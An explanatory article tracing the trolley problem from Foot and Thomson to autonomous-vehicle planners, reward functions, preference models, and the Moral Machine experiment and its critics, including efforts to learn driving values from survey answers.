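# Autonomous vehicles, the trolley problem and learning values from users

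## The trolley problem, self-driving software and the idea of learning values

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. People who ask whether an AV can drive ethically have often cited the trolley problem, a family of cases from moral philosophy in which saving several people means the death of one. In value learning, a more technical idea, software infers what people want or approve of from their choices, corrections or behaviour, so engineers do not have to write it all down in advance. Both ideas are relevant to the planner, the part of the driving software that compares the paths a car could take over the next few seconds and picks one.

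### The cases and what they were for

The first trolley case appeared in an argument about abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) wanted to test a principle that Catholic writers used to decide when a doctor may act to save a pregnant woman. Under this principle, the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at that harm as an end or a means. Foot looked for parallel conflicts among people already born so that she could set aside the rights of the unborn for a while.

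Foot compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram cannot stop it and can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track he chooses. In the second, rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. A judge does not know who committed it, and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each choice exchanges one life for five. Yet Foot assumed her readers would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and that most of them would be appalled by the judge's plan.

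The trolley problem is the difference between those two reactions. As Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem*, philosophers usually mean a comparison of two cases with the same harms but different verdicts. They keep the deaths the same and vary other features to find the one that changes people's judgement. Popular versions often leave out the comparison and give a single tragic choice.

Double effect does explain the pair. The driver foresees a death but doesn't need it, and he would be delighted if the man on the track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived. The judge needs his man to die. Foot thought the distinction between negative duties, to refrain from injuring people, and positive duties, to bring them aid, explained more. Negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can, but the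 judge would injure one man to aid five.

Foot tested the two explanations with a case in which they seem to give different answers. Five hospital patients will live if the staff manufacture a certain gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who cannot be moved. His death would be a side effect that helps no one, so the doctrine of double effect gives no obvious reason against making the gas. Making it still seems wrong, and the stricter duty not to injure explains why. Foot concluded that in such cases the distinction between injuring and aiding matters a great deal and the distinction between intending and foreseeing rather little. She did not claim that injuring one person to save many is always wrong.

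Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the problem its name, then challenged Foot's answer. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) has the driver faint and puts a bystander next to a switch that would send the trolley on to the side track. He would kill one person by throwing the switch and let five die by doing nothing. If killing one is worse than letting five die, he must leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought he was permitted to throw it.

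In Thomson's footbridge case, a heavy man is leaning over the rail of a bridge above the track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. Everyone she had asked said that this would be wrong, even though one person would die and five would live, as in the bystander case. She proposed that the bystander may turn the trolley because he makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and because the means he uses do not in themselves infringe anyone's rights. Pushing the man off the bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning the trolley would wrong nobody if it happened to miss.

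A Harvard course handout, *Case Study 2* (2007), gives a counterexample to Thomson's explanation from the philosopher Frances Kamm. The five sit on a giant turntable, and pushing it carries them out of the trolley's way but crushes a bystander. Critics of Thomson's explanation hold that pushing the turntable is permissible. If they are right, her explanation is too narrow, because nobody has redirected the trolley. Lillehammer reports that Thomson herself later came to deny that the bystander at the switch may throw it.

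In her paper, Foot took it as settled what the tram driver should do and used that verdict to work out a principle. She knew the example was artificial, and remarked that in real life the driver could almost never be sure the one man would die. She deliberately set this uncertainty aside, partly because some outcomes in medicine, her actual subject, are almost certain.

### From the track to the road

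Between about 2012 and 2016, as self-driving prototypes became familiar, writers on technology and ethics began applying the trolley problem to autonomous vehicles (AVs). In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin argued that some driving decisions require more than mechanically applying traffic law and plotting a safe path, and that the industry had done little of the work needed to deal with them. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, could list dozens of articles that applied Foot's paper to AVs.

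Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, wrote one of the clearest examples, the tunnel problem. His version in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) puts the reader in an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before the car enters a tunnel, a child runs out, trips and lies in the middle of the lane. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the entrance and kill the passenger.

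Millar asked how the car should react, but he was more interested in who should decide. He argued that for the person in the car this is an end-of-life decision, and that doctors leave such decisions, like whether to have chemotherapy or resuscitation, to patients who are able to make them. In his view, a designer who fixes the outcome for every buyer is as paternalistic as a doctor who overrides such a patient. Millar thought cars would be impossible to design if users had to be asked about everything, so he suggested that engineers seek their consent in proportion to what is at stake. Users would have to choose well before the emergency because, as Roger Crisp pointed out in *The Tunnel Problem*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, an override button is no help when there is no time to press it.

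The medical comparison fails because a patient who refuses treatment risks her own life, whereas a passenger who tells the car to drive straight on sacrifices the child's. Still, Millar had raised the possibility that the people who use a car should have a say in how it behaves. When the Open Roboethics initiative polled readers on the tunnel case, 44% wanted the passenger to decide, 33% wanted lawmakers to and 12% the designer. The respondents were readers who chose to answer, so the poll is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

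The purpose of the trolley problem also changed when it was applied to self-driving cars. Foot compared two cases to explain why we judge them differently. The tunnel problem is a single case, and the aim is an answer that an engineer could program. This made it easy to move on to collecting many people's answers, as the Moral Machine, an online survey of crash dilemmas, later did.

### How the software drives

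Most self-driving software works in stages. In the perception stage, neural networks detect, identify and locate objects using data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ultrasonic sensors. In the prediction stage, the software estimates what those objects will do, such as whether a pedestrian waiting at a crossing will step out. The planner then generates possible paths, scores them against those predictions and picks the best, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second.

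Mistakes in perception carry over into prediction and planning. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. LaCroix recounts that its software had apparently switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and each label implies a different prediction of where she would go next. The tunnel problem assumes that perception and prediction are complete and free of error, whereas a real planner works from probabilities.

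The software scores paths with a reward function, a formula that gives each path or action a number. Engineers call it a cost function when the sign is reversed. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist, and its reward function subtracts 1 point for every second of delay, 4 points for every metre by which the car passes closer than 1.5 metres, and 2 points for crossing the centre line. These numbers are invented, but the form is common. Staying behind the cyclist delays the car by six seconds and scores −6. Squeezing past inside the lane, one metre from the cyclist, causes no delay and scores −2. Waiting one second and then swinging wide over the line scores −3. The car squeezes past because that option has the highest score. If an engineer doubles the penalty for closeness from 4 to 8, squeezing past scores −4, so the car swings wide instead.

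Although nobody dies in this example, choosing between 4 and 8 means judging how much of other people's time a cyclist's safety margin is worth. Leaving out such trade-offs doesn't avoid the judgement, because a rule that nothing can outweigh is equivalent to an infinitely large penalty. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an essay that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reposted from The Atlantic, describes a car that treats a double yellow line as absolute. When a small branch sticks out into its lane, the car stops dead where a person would drift around the branch, and the human drivers behind hit the car.

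Some developers train a single network to turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a system may have no list of scored paths to inspect, though a reward function can still shape its training.

### Who can give feedback

Who can correct the software depends on how much of the driving it does. Driving automation is usually rated from 0 to 5 on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

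| Level | Who drives | Who can respond to the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A person, at level 1 with help such as adaptive cruise control | The driver, with the wheel and pedals |
| 2 | Software steers and sets the speed; a person must watch the road throughout | The supervising driver, by taking control |
| 3 | Software, in set conditions; a person must take control when the car asks | The same person, who is close to being a passenger between requests |
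| 4 | Software alone, within a set area or set conditions | Passengers, and remote workers who help a car that is stuck |
| 5 | Software alone, everywhere | Passengers and remote workers |

Paid raters can contribute at any level because they work from recordings or simulations and don't need to be in the car. Drivers, passengers and raters provide different information. A takeover, when the driver seizes control from the software, shows that the driver objected to something but not what it was. A passenger may give a whole trip a single rating, such as three stars out of five. A rater can compare two ways of passing the same cyclist without time pressure or fear, but the cyclist has no way to give feedback.

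Engineers speak of a human in the loop when people's input keeps changing or checking what a system does. A company that surveys a thousand people once, sets the software's weights and ships the car has consulted people without putting them in the loop. Revising the weights every month in response to drivers' takeovers would put them in it. People can shape split-second crash choices only beforehand or afterwards, not while they are happening. LaCroix notes that these choices do not depend on full automation, since human reactions are too slow to help at any level of automation.

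### From choices to scores

People find it hard to say how many points a metre of clearance is worth. Choosing between two clips is much easier, so a common method of value learning works backwards from choices to scores. It needs a preference model, which predicts which of two options a person will choose from the difference between their scores. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

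P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If two options have equal scores, the model predicts that people choose each one half the time. If option A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every path doesn't change them.

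In the cyclist example, squeezing past leads by one point under the first set of weights (−2 against −3), so the model predicts that 73 riders in 100 will prefer it. If 100 riders watch both manoeuvres and 73 prefer the wide pass instead, the prediction is wrong, and the learning program adjusts the weights until the wide pass leads by one point. It can do this by raising the closeness penalty to 8, or by leaving that penalty at 4 and dropping the one for crossing the line to zero, which gives −2 for squeezing past and −1 for going wide. The first adjustment implies that riders care about the cyclist, while the second implies only that they don't mind crossing the centre line. Both fit the 100 answers equally well, but the two resulting cars would behave differently on an empty road with a branch in the lane. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher has to find a comparison for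 which they predict different answers, as Foot did for her two principles with the hospital gas example.

The formula also treats the riders as one person whose choices are somewhat inconsistent. If, of 100 riders, 73 would always want the wide pass and 27 would always want the close one, the record would look the same as if all 100 wavered between the two, and the learned scores would not distinguish these cases.

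Machine learning developers usually measure how well a system performs with a benchmark, which is a dataset and a metric used to score and compare systems on a task. LaCroix gives the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the best program so far names the object correctly on its first guess in 85% of cases, a new program has to beat 85%. This works because someone can check whether a photograph shows a dog. For a trolley-style dilemma, a forced choice between two harmful outcomes of an unavoidable crash, the label records what most respondents preferred. LaCroix objects that a high score then measures agreement with those respondents, not whether they were right.

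## What people say and do when a crash cannot be avoided

Such labels have mostly come from people answering questions on a website, and their answers depend a good deal on what they are asked. For example, many people who say a car should sacrifice its passenger to save a crowd also say they would rather not own such a car.

### Approving of a car and buying one

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, reported six surveys they ran between June and November 2015. *Science* published the work in 2016. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each person 25 cents. Every survey ended with an easy question about the scene, such as how many pedestrians were on the road, and the researchers excluded the roughly 10% of participants who got it wrong.

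In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents also rated the most moral way to program a car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. When 451 other people considered sacrificing a passenger to save a single pedestrian, the average approval rate was only 23%, but it rose with the number of pedestrians the car could save. Millar's tunnel presents roughly the same one-for-one choice, although his pedestrian is a child.

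The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car with another person, in some versions a member of their own family. Even then, they rated the sacrifice slightly above the midpoint of the moral scale. Respondents also rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if ten or twenty pedestrians died, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and the family member.

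In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several programs for autonomous cars. They did this three times, rating how moral each program was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car with it. A program that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for buying. Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma because everyone gains if others buy the self-sacrificing car, but each person is tempted not to buy one.

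A law is the usual remedy for a social dilemma, so Bonnefon and colleagues asked about one in their last two surveys. In the first, 376 people considered several scenarios. Support was highest for a law that made software sacrifice one person to save ten, but average agreement was still only about 40 out of 100. In the second, another 393 people rated how likely they were to consider a car. The median was 59 for a car free of such a rule and 21 for one that had to obey it. The researchers concluded that a law requiring cars to minimise casualties might increase deaths overall if it put people off vehicles that crash less often.

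The figures for buying are the weakest part of this evidence. Nobody in 2015 could buy such a car, the questions gave no price, and each respondent had just read about dying in one. A real buyer might care more about a car's overall safety record than about a sacrifice that would almost never happen. The authors warned that the gap reflected opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last. The contrast between the answers is more reliable than the figures, because the same people approved of a program and then rated it lower as a purchase. A developer who wants to learn people's values would therefore get different scores depending on whether they asked what cars should do or what people want for themselves.

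### Forty million answers to nine contrasts

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) was far larger. The team, which included Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, put the Moral Machine online in June 2016 as a kind of serious game and eventually offered it in ten languages. By December 2017 they had collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

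Each screen showed two pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed another. The visitor clicked on the picture that showed what they thought the car should do. Each group had between one and five members, chosen from twenty characters, including a baby in a stroller, an elderly woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

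The researchers wanted to measure nine contrasts. Six concerned who would die: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, the young or the old, women or men, the fit or the less fit, and people of higher or lower social status. The other three concerned the situation: whether the car stayed on course or swerved, whether it spared passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two for each contrast between characters and one assembled entirely at random. The program also shuffled the three features of the situation across the dilemmas, which gave about 26 million possible combinations.

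This shuffling let the researchers separate the contrasts. To find the effect of age, they subtracted how often respondents spared the older group from how often they spared the younger one. In any single dilemma, a respondent might have spared the child because the child had a green light, or because the old man was already in the car's path. Over millions of dilemmas, these reasons favored the young and the old equally often, so they cancel out and the remaining difference is due to age. Statisticians call this difference the average marginal component effect.

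The gap for age was 0.49. Since one group always died, this means that respondents spared the younger group about three times in four. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong. The weakest preference was for staying on course over swerving, with a gap of 0.06, or about 53 choices to 47. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was the next weakest, and those for women and for fit people were also weak. The preferences for people who obeyed the law and for people of high status were of intermediate strength.

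The team also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. A girl was 15 percentage points more likely to survive than a man or woman. The other characters favoured most were the baby, the boy and the pregnant woman. Criminals were less likely to survive than dogs but more likely to survive than cats.

The size of an effect like this depends on the questions as well as the people answering them. In the dilemmas about age, a younger group always faced an older one. Awad and colleagues later added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as young people against young people, but left them out of the main results. They noted that giving the new dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, while the effect of numbers would stay the same and the effects of the situation would grow. The effect of age would drop to about 0.25 without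 any change in people's preferences. Researchers can use the figures to rank preferences within one set of dilemmas, but a programmer could not use them directly as weights in a car's software.

As with the riders in the previous section, the average does not show how many people share a preference. The effect of age, roughly 0.5, would be about the same if half the respondents always saved the young and the other half picked at random.

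### Differences between countries

The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They described each country by its nine effects and used an algorithm to group countries with similar profiles, which produced three clusters. The cluster they called Western contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some territories with French ties.

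The clusters differed mainly in how strong their preferences were. Respondents in the Eastern cluster favoured the young and people of high status much less than others did, and those in the Southern cluster favoured both much more. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women and for the fit. All three clusters had a moderate preference for people who cross legally and a weak one for pedestrians over passengers.

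Some of these differences are correlated with other facts about the countries. People in countries with weaker institutions and lower incomes were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and people in more unequal countries favoured the rich over the poor more strongly. Countries that were culturally further from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, also tended to differ more from it in their Moral Machine answers, with a correlation of 0.49. Awad and colleagues took such patterns as a sign that the data are reliable despite how they got their sample.

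### Who answered, and what they knew

The participants were people who had come across the website and chosen to play. Most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% of those who filled in the questionnaire about themselves were women. The researchers reweighted the answers from the United States to match the Census Bureau's American Community Survey on sex, age, income and education. After this, every preference kept its direction and rank except the one between passengers and pedestrians, which was already small.

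Reweighting can correct only for traits that someone has measured. It can give young men less weight and older women more, but everyone in the sample still plays ethics games online. The correlation with culture doesn't rule out this bias, because if the game attracted the same unusual type of person in every country, the differences between countries could remain even if all the averages were off. The enormous sample makes the random error tiny (the standard error on the age effect is 0.0008) but doesn't reduce the bias. The researchers advised policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what societies prefer, and added that their respondents probably resemble early buyers of driverless cars.

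Respondents also had information that no car has. The picture showed them exactly who would die under each option, and the optional text described each victim, for example as a female doctor. Awad and colleagues conceded that such certainty is technologically unrealistic but said they needed it to keep the project manageable. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues later defended the simple scenarios as good experimental practice. They argued that a realistic crash involves so many factors that people's answers would apply to few other cases, whereas a simple scenario can isolate the effect of one factor.

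That is a fair defence of the experiment as psychology, but a weaker one for using the answers in a planner, which has to weigh extra risk to one person against reduced risk to another. Someone who would sacrifice an old man to save a child from certain death has not said whether a car should move ten centimetres closer to the old man to make a very unlikely collision with the child slightly less likely. The status labels have a more basic problem, because sensors can sometimes distinguish a child from an adult by height but cannot distinguish an executive from a homeless person, or a criminal from anybody else. The researchers said that they did not endorse valuing some people above others or want cars to discriminate on these grounds.

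### When people may choose equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer that the differences between potential victims shouldn't matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this omission had produced much of the apparent preference for treating people unequally. They recruited people in the United States and Britain from panels selected to resemble each population by age, sex and ethnicity, and kept 2,352 after attention checks. Each person answered separate questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each of eight contrasts, which did not include pets. A random half had to choose which group the car should kill, while the others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

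When the only options were saving women or saving men, 87.7% of respondents wanted the car to save women, but when equal treatment was added as a third option, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer, and about 80% chose it when the question was whether to save children or elderly people.

Both results about gender can be true of the same public. People who think a car should ignore sex but have to pick anyway will follow any slight inclination they have, and if most lean the same way, the total looks like a strong preference. On the Moral Machine, gender was always mixed with other factors, such as who was in the car and which way it was heading, and the preference for women was among the four weakest. Bigman and Gray illustrated the danger with race, which the website had avoided. A forced choice between black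 and white victims might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, published with the critique. The first two options described the car as killing children or killing elderly people, but the third did not use the word "kill". An equally accurate third option would have had the car indiscriminately kill both, and fewer people might have chosen it.

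Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). For lawfulness, though, 53.1% preferred to spare the person who obeyed the law. The reply pointed out that the share choosing equality had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points between the two wordings on half of the questions. So the wording affects the answers, but not enough to account for the majorities on gender, fitness and status.

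The Moral Machine team also had unpublished evidence from sliders that visitors could set after judging 13 dilemmas. Each slider covered one contrast, for example with a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and leaving it in the middle meant that the difference should not count. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving. It was also the most common for social status, although the same users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. The team accepted that, for status, the forced choices had probably picked up a bias that people would not want anyone to act on. For species, numbers, age and lawfulness, however, users clearly favoured one side on the sliders too.

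The sliders are not a neutral measure either. Users saw them right after 13 rounds of deciding who should die, and each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have anchored the answer.

Across the methods, people want cars to save more lives and to ignore gender and social status. The results differ on age. It had one of the strongest effects in the dilemmas, and answers on the sliders leaned clearly one way, yet most of Bigman and Gray's respondents rejected age as a basis for choosing. This matters for policy because Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinctions by personal features, including age, in 2017. Awad and colleagues warned that governments taking this position should expect a backlash when a car kills children to spare adults. Bigman and Gray's result makes the size of that backlash hard to predict.

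Bigman and Gray's third study doesn't resolve the question of age. They asked 993 people to choose between a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, and a car that also considered personal features. The first car was chosen by 89.9%. But the second car grouped personal features together, so people who wanted cars to spare children and ignore wealth could not express that preference. Bigman and Gray had found the same weakness in the Moral Machine.

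Paulo and several co-authors, including Bigman, argue that people can understand "equal treatment" in different ways, and propose the concept of impartiality instead. A car could treat everyone equally by tossing a coin, by never leaving its lane, or by saving the larger group whoever is in it. If five people are ahead and one is to the side, a car that stays in its lane kills five, a car that saves the larger group kills one, and a car that tosses a coin is equally likely to do either. Respondents who chose equality between men and women had not chosen among these rules, but their answers to the question about numbers suggest that many would favour saving the larger group.

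### Experts give their reasons

The opinions of the people who build AVs may influence how the cars behave more directly. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts for *All things equal*. Thirty-three had worked on AV development, ten more broadly on automation or traffic control, and three for regulators. About half belonged to a Swiss group, and nearly all worked in Western countries. The researchers sought out suitable people and then recruited others they recommended, so the interviews show which opinions exist among experts but not how common each one is in the profession.

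Each expert considered two cases. In the first, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. The expert knew nothing about either pedestrian, and the interviewer asked what they would like to know, so any mention of age or jaywalking came from the expert first. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit the boulder and kill the occupant or swerve on to the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewer then changed the details, such as by adding passengers or making one person pregnant, to see what would change the expert's mind.

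Thirteen experts kept their opinion in both cases, eight changed it in both, eight changed it in only one, and eleven wavered. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives, much as the public does. Some of them argued as engineers that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so the outcome is easier to predict if the car steers towards the individual.

Ten experts put the rules of the road first. One of them refused to send the car on to the pavement however many passengers would die, arguing that roads are for cars and the pedestrian has nothing to do with the emergency. Eight refused to do so in the boulder case on grounds of responsibility, arguing that the occupant has accepted the risk of travelling by car and the person on the pavement has not. One applied this to children in the car, since their parents had chosen the vehicle for them. Five considered a person's moral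 character, and a few put themselves first.

The remaining six would not really answer. One said that a technology should be stopped if it had to toss coins more than very rarely. Another rejected the idea that the car had only two options and wanted it to distribute risk according to several principles. On the Moral Machine, someone with that view would have had to click on one of the pictures or leave the site.

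The interviews give experts' reasons for their choices, which the website's millions of clicks do not. On the website, the preference for pedestrians over passengers was nearly the weakest of all. An expert who thinks passengers have accepted a risk and one who thinks cars must stay off pavements may both protect the pedestrian in the boulder case, but they would disagree if the pedestrian had run into the road.

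### Behind a virtual wheel

Researchers use simulators to record what people do in the driver's seat. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) had 105 people wear headsets and drive a virtual car along a foggy suburban road. People, animals or objects blocked both lanes, and the driver had to choose which to hit. Participants had about four seconds to decide in some trials and about one second in others.

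The researchers then found that a very simple kind of statistical model predicted the choices well. It assigned each obstacle a single number for the value of its life and predicted that the driver would spare the one with the higher number. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model in the previous section, with obstacles in place of manoeuvres. People's choices became less consistent when they had only one second to decide. Sütfeld and his co-authors saw this as an argument for letting software decide, since it would not be rushed in the same way.

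Faulhaber and colleagues also used virtual driving in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (preprint 2017, journal publication 2019). They varied the size of the groups and the ages of the virtual people. In some trials one group stood on a pavement, and in others the driver could save people only by sacrificing himself. Participants generally spared as many people as possible, and the other features had limited influence.

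The word "utilitarianism" in the title goes slightly beyond what steering can show. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best total outcome, so they would recommend turning towards one person to avoid several. But a driver who does this may just be choosing the emptier lane, as drivers do every day. The experts' point about the predictability of groups is another reason to steer the same way.

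Researchers can build such experiments more cheaply with TrolleyMod, free software that Behzadan, Minton and Munir (2018) describe in *TrolleyMod v1.0*. They made it by modifying CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They thought the Moral Machine's pictures left out details that matter to a driver, and they hoped recorded choices could be used to train cars to follow society's values. The paper reports no participants.

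TrolleyMod has realistic physics and graphics, but the car accelerates by itself and the participant can only swerve left or right, not brake. Experimenters can add invisible barriers so that the car is bound to hit one of the groups or some other object. If it misses all the intended victims, the program resets the car's direction and continues until there is another collision, so avoiding everyone does not count as an answer. The data therefore consist entirely of choices about whom to hit, even if every participant would have braked. Participants face the same form of choice as in the Moral Machine, with more lifelike scenery.

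### Where stated and acted choices meet

Survey respondents approve of saving the larger group, and people driving in simulators mostly do so. The evidence on age is less clear. Age was one of the three dominant preferences on the Moral Machine, but in Faulhaber's experiments it had only a limited influence compared with the number of people. The two designs differ so much that these results may not conflict. A fair test would present the same scene to the same people in a questionnaire and in a simulator.

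The sharpest conflict in this evidence is within the surveys, between the car people approve of and the car they would buy. Simulators are poorly suited to settling which of the two reveals what people really want, because drivers who sacrifice themselves in a simulator face no more danger than people answering a survey. Simulators do add time pressure, which seems to make choices less consistent.

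Awad and colleagues argue that drivers' reactions are irrelevant. They wanted to know what people think is best when they can consider the question calmly, because a car can follow that judgement where a frightened driver would act on impulse. This argument is persuasive for a crash that unfolds within a second, but less so for choices that drivers have time to make, such as how much room to give a cyclist. A person's driving in those cases may reflect a settled preference better than a survey answer does, or it may just be a bad habit, and the steering record alone is not enough to tell which.

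## Machines trained and scored on trolley-style dilemmas

For a car to act on people's considered judgement, someone has to turn their answers into a rule that also works for crashes no respondent saw. Several groups have built such rules from the Moral Machine's data. Others use the same data to score software by how closely its choices match the public's.

### Averaging 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built the first of these rules from 18,254,285 answers by 1,303,778 visitors, about 14 answers each. The team brought together members of the Moral Machine project and computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University. Ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles that an engineer could program, so the team proposed that a car should do what the public as a whole would choose. They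 meant this as a last resort, for dilemmas that the car cannot avoid by technical means and that the law does not resolve.

Their program describes each outcome of a dilemma with 23 numbers. These include how many of each of the twenty characters are in the group, the size of the group, whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. For each voter, the program then looks for 23 weights. Multiplying the numbers by the weights and adding up the results gives the outcome's score. A preference model closely related to Bradley–Terry connects the scores to the voter's choices:

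P(A preferred to B) = Φ(score A − score B)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. A lead of one point means the voter picks A about 84% of the time, compared with 73% under Bradley–Terry. The program keeps the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

It then averages the 1.3 million sets of weights into a single set in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models. On the road, the car would score its options with the averaged weights and take the highest-scoring one.

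Different voting rules can elect different winners from the same ballots, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule hardly matters for preferences generated by a single model of this kind. The highest-scoring option is a winner under any rule that treats all voters and all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in a voter's ranking. The proof applies only after the voters' models have been averaged, and averaging can overturn a majority. Suppose two voters' models favour option A by 1 point each and a third favours option B by 3. The average favours B by a third of a point. If equal numbers of votes were drawn from each model instead, A would win with about 56% of the vote, since the first two models produce a vote for A 84% of the time and the third almost never does.

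The researchers ran 3,000 test dilemmas, comparing the averaged model's choice with the winner of a simulated vote among the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures show that little is lost when one model stands in for 1.3 million others, but not how accurately the system predicts what the public wants. If the individual models misrepresent their voters, the averaged model can inherit the error and still match the simulated vote 98.2% of the time.

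With 23 weights to learn from about 14 answers per voter, many different sets of weights fit a voter's record equally well. The researchers also tested the learning step on artificial voters whose true weights they knew. When outcomes had 20 features, it picked the right winner among five options 74.6% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 88.2% of the time with 100. The researchers acknowledged that 14 answers might be too few for accurate models, but they expected much of the noise to cancel out across so many people.

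The same method has worked better with fewer, better-informed voters. In a later project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees judged which organisations should receive donated food. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

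For The Outline's *What would the average human do?*, a reporter asked Ariel Procaccia, a co-author of the research, whom the Moral Machine system would kill. It would kill one person to save two, a criminal to save a non-criminal, and a homeless person to save someone with a home. Procaccia said the system was a proof of concept and not ready for deployment.

The system's treatment of the homeless person shows that a program can learn accurately from its data and still misrepresent people's values. The forced choices had probably picked up a bias about social status that most people reject, as Bigman and Gray's results suggest, and the voting system turned that bias into a weight. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves questioned whether gender and profession belonged among the features, and pointed out that the data contained nothing about probabilities or degrees of harm.

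### Learning a person's values from eight answers

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that extracts more information from short records of respondents' choices. The program first breaks the characters into 18 more general features. A female doctor counts once as female and once as a doctor, so a choice about her also provides evidence about how the respondent values other women and other doctors. The program then computes scores and applies the Bradley–Terry formula.

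The model is hierarchical, meaning that it estimates a group's values and each member's values together. It assumes that people's weights vary around a group average, and it estimates that average, how much the weights vary and which weights tend to go together. If people who favour babies usually favour pregnant women too, the model can use someone's choices about babies to estimate how much she favours pregnant women. A person's estimated weights stay near the group average when she has given few answers and move away from it as she gives more.

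Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 respondents and sampled groups of 4 to 128 people. They trained the model on each person's first eight answers and had it predict the other five. Its accuracy improved as the groups grew. A version that treated each respondent separately did not improve, because it did not use other people's answers. Noothigattu and colleagues cited this result in a revision of their own paper as a remedy for their sparse data.

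This is a better test than the 98.2%, since it checks predictions against real answers that the program had not used. Response times offered some further support, as 1,727 American respondents took longer over dilemmas in which the model gave the two options nearly equal chances. A small difference in score therefore seems to correspond to real hesitation. Kim and colleagues described their work as a step towards ethical AI, but they showed only that their model was good at predicting how people answer Moral Machine questions. They left open how to combine individual values into a decision, though they suggested using the voting system.

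*Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Thapa, Griffith and Rathore, uses the survey answers to train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. The agent moves around a small grid and can flip a switch that diverts a trolley from several people towards one. Its choice receives two scores, each based on a moral theory. The utilitarian score loses a point for every death. The deontological score, which represents a rule against causing harm, loses a point if the agent diverts the trolley and nothing if it leaves the trolley alone. The researchers used Moral Machine answers to set the weight of each theory.

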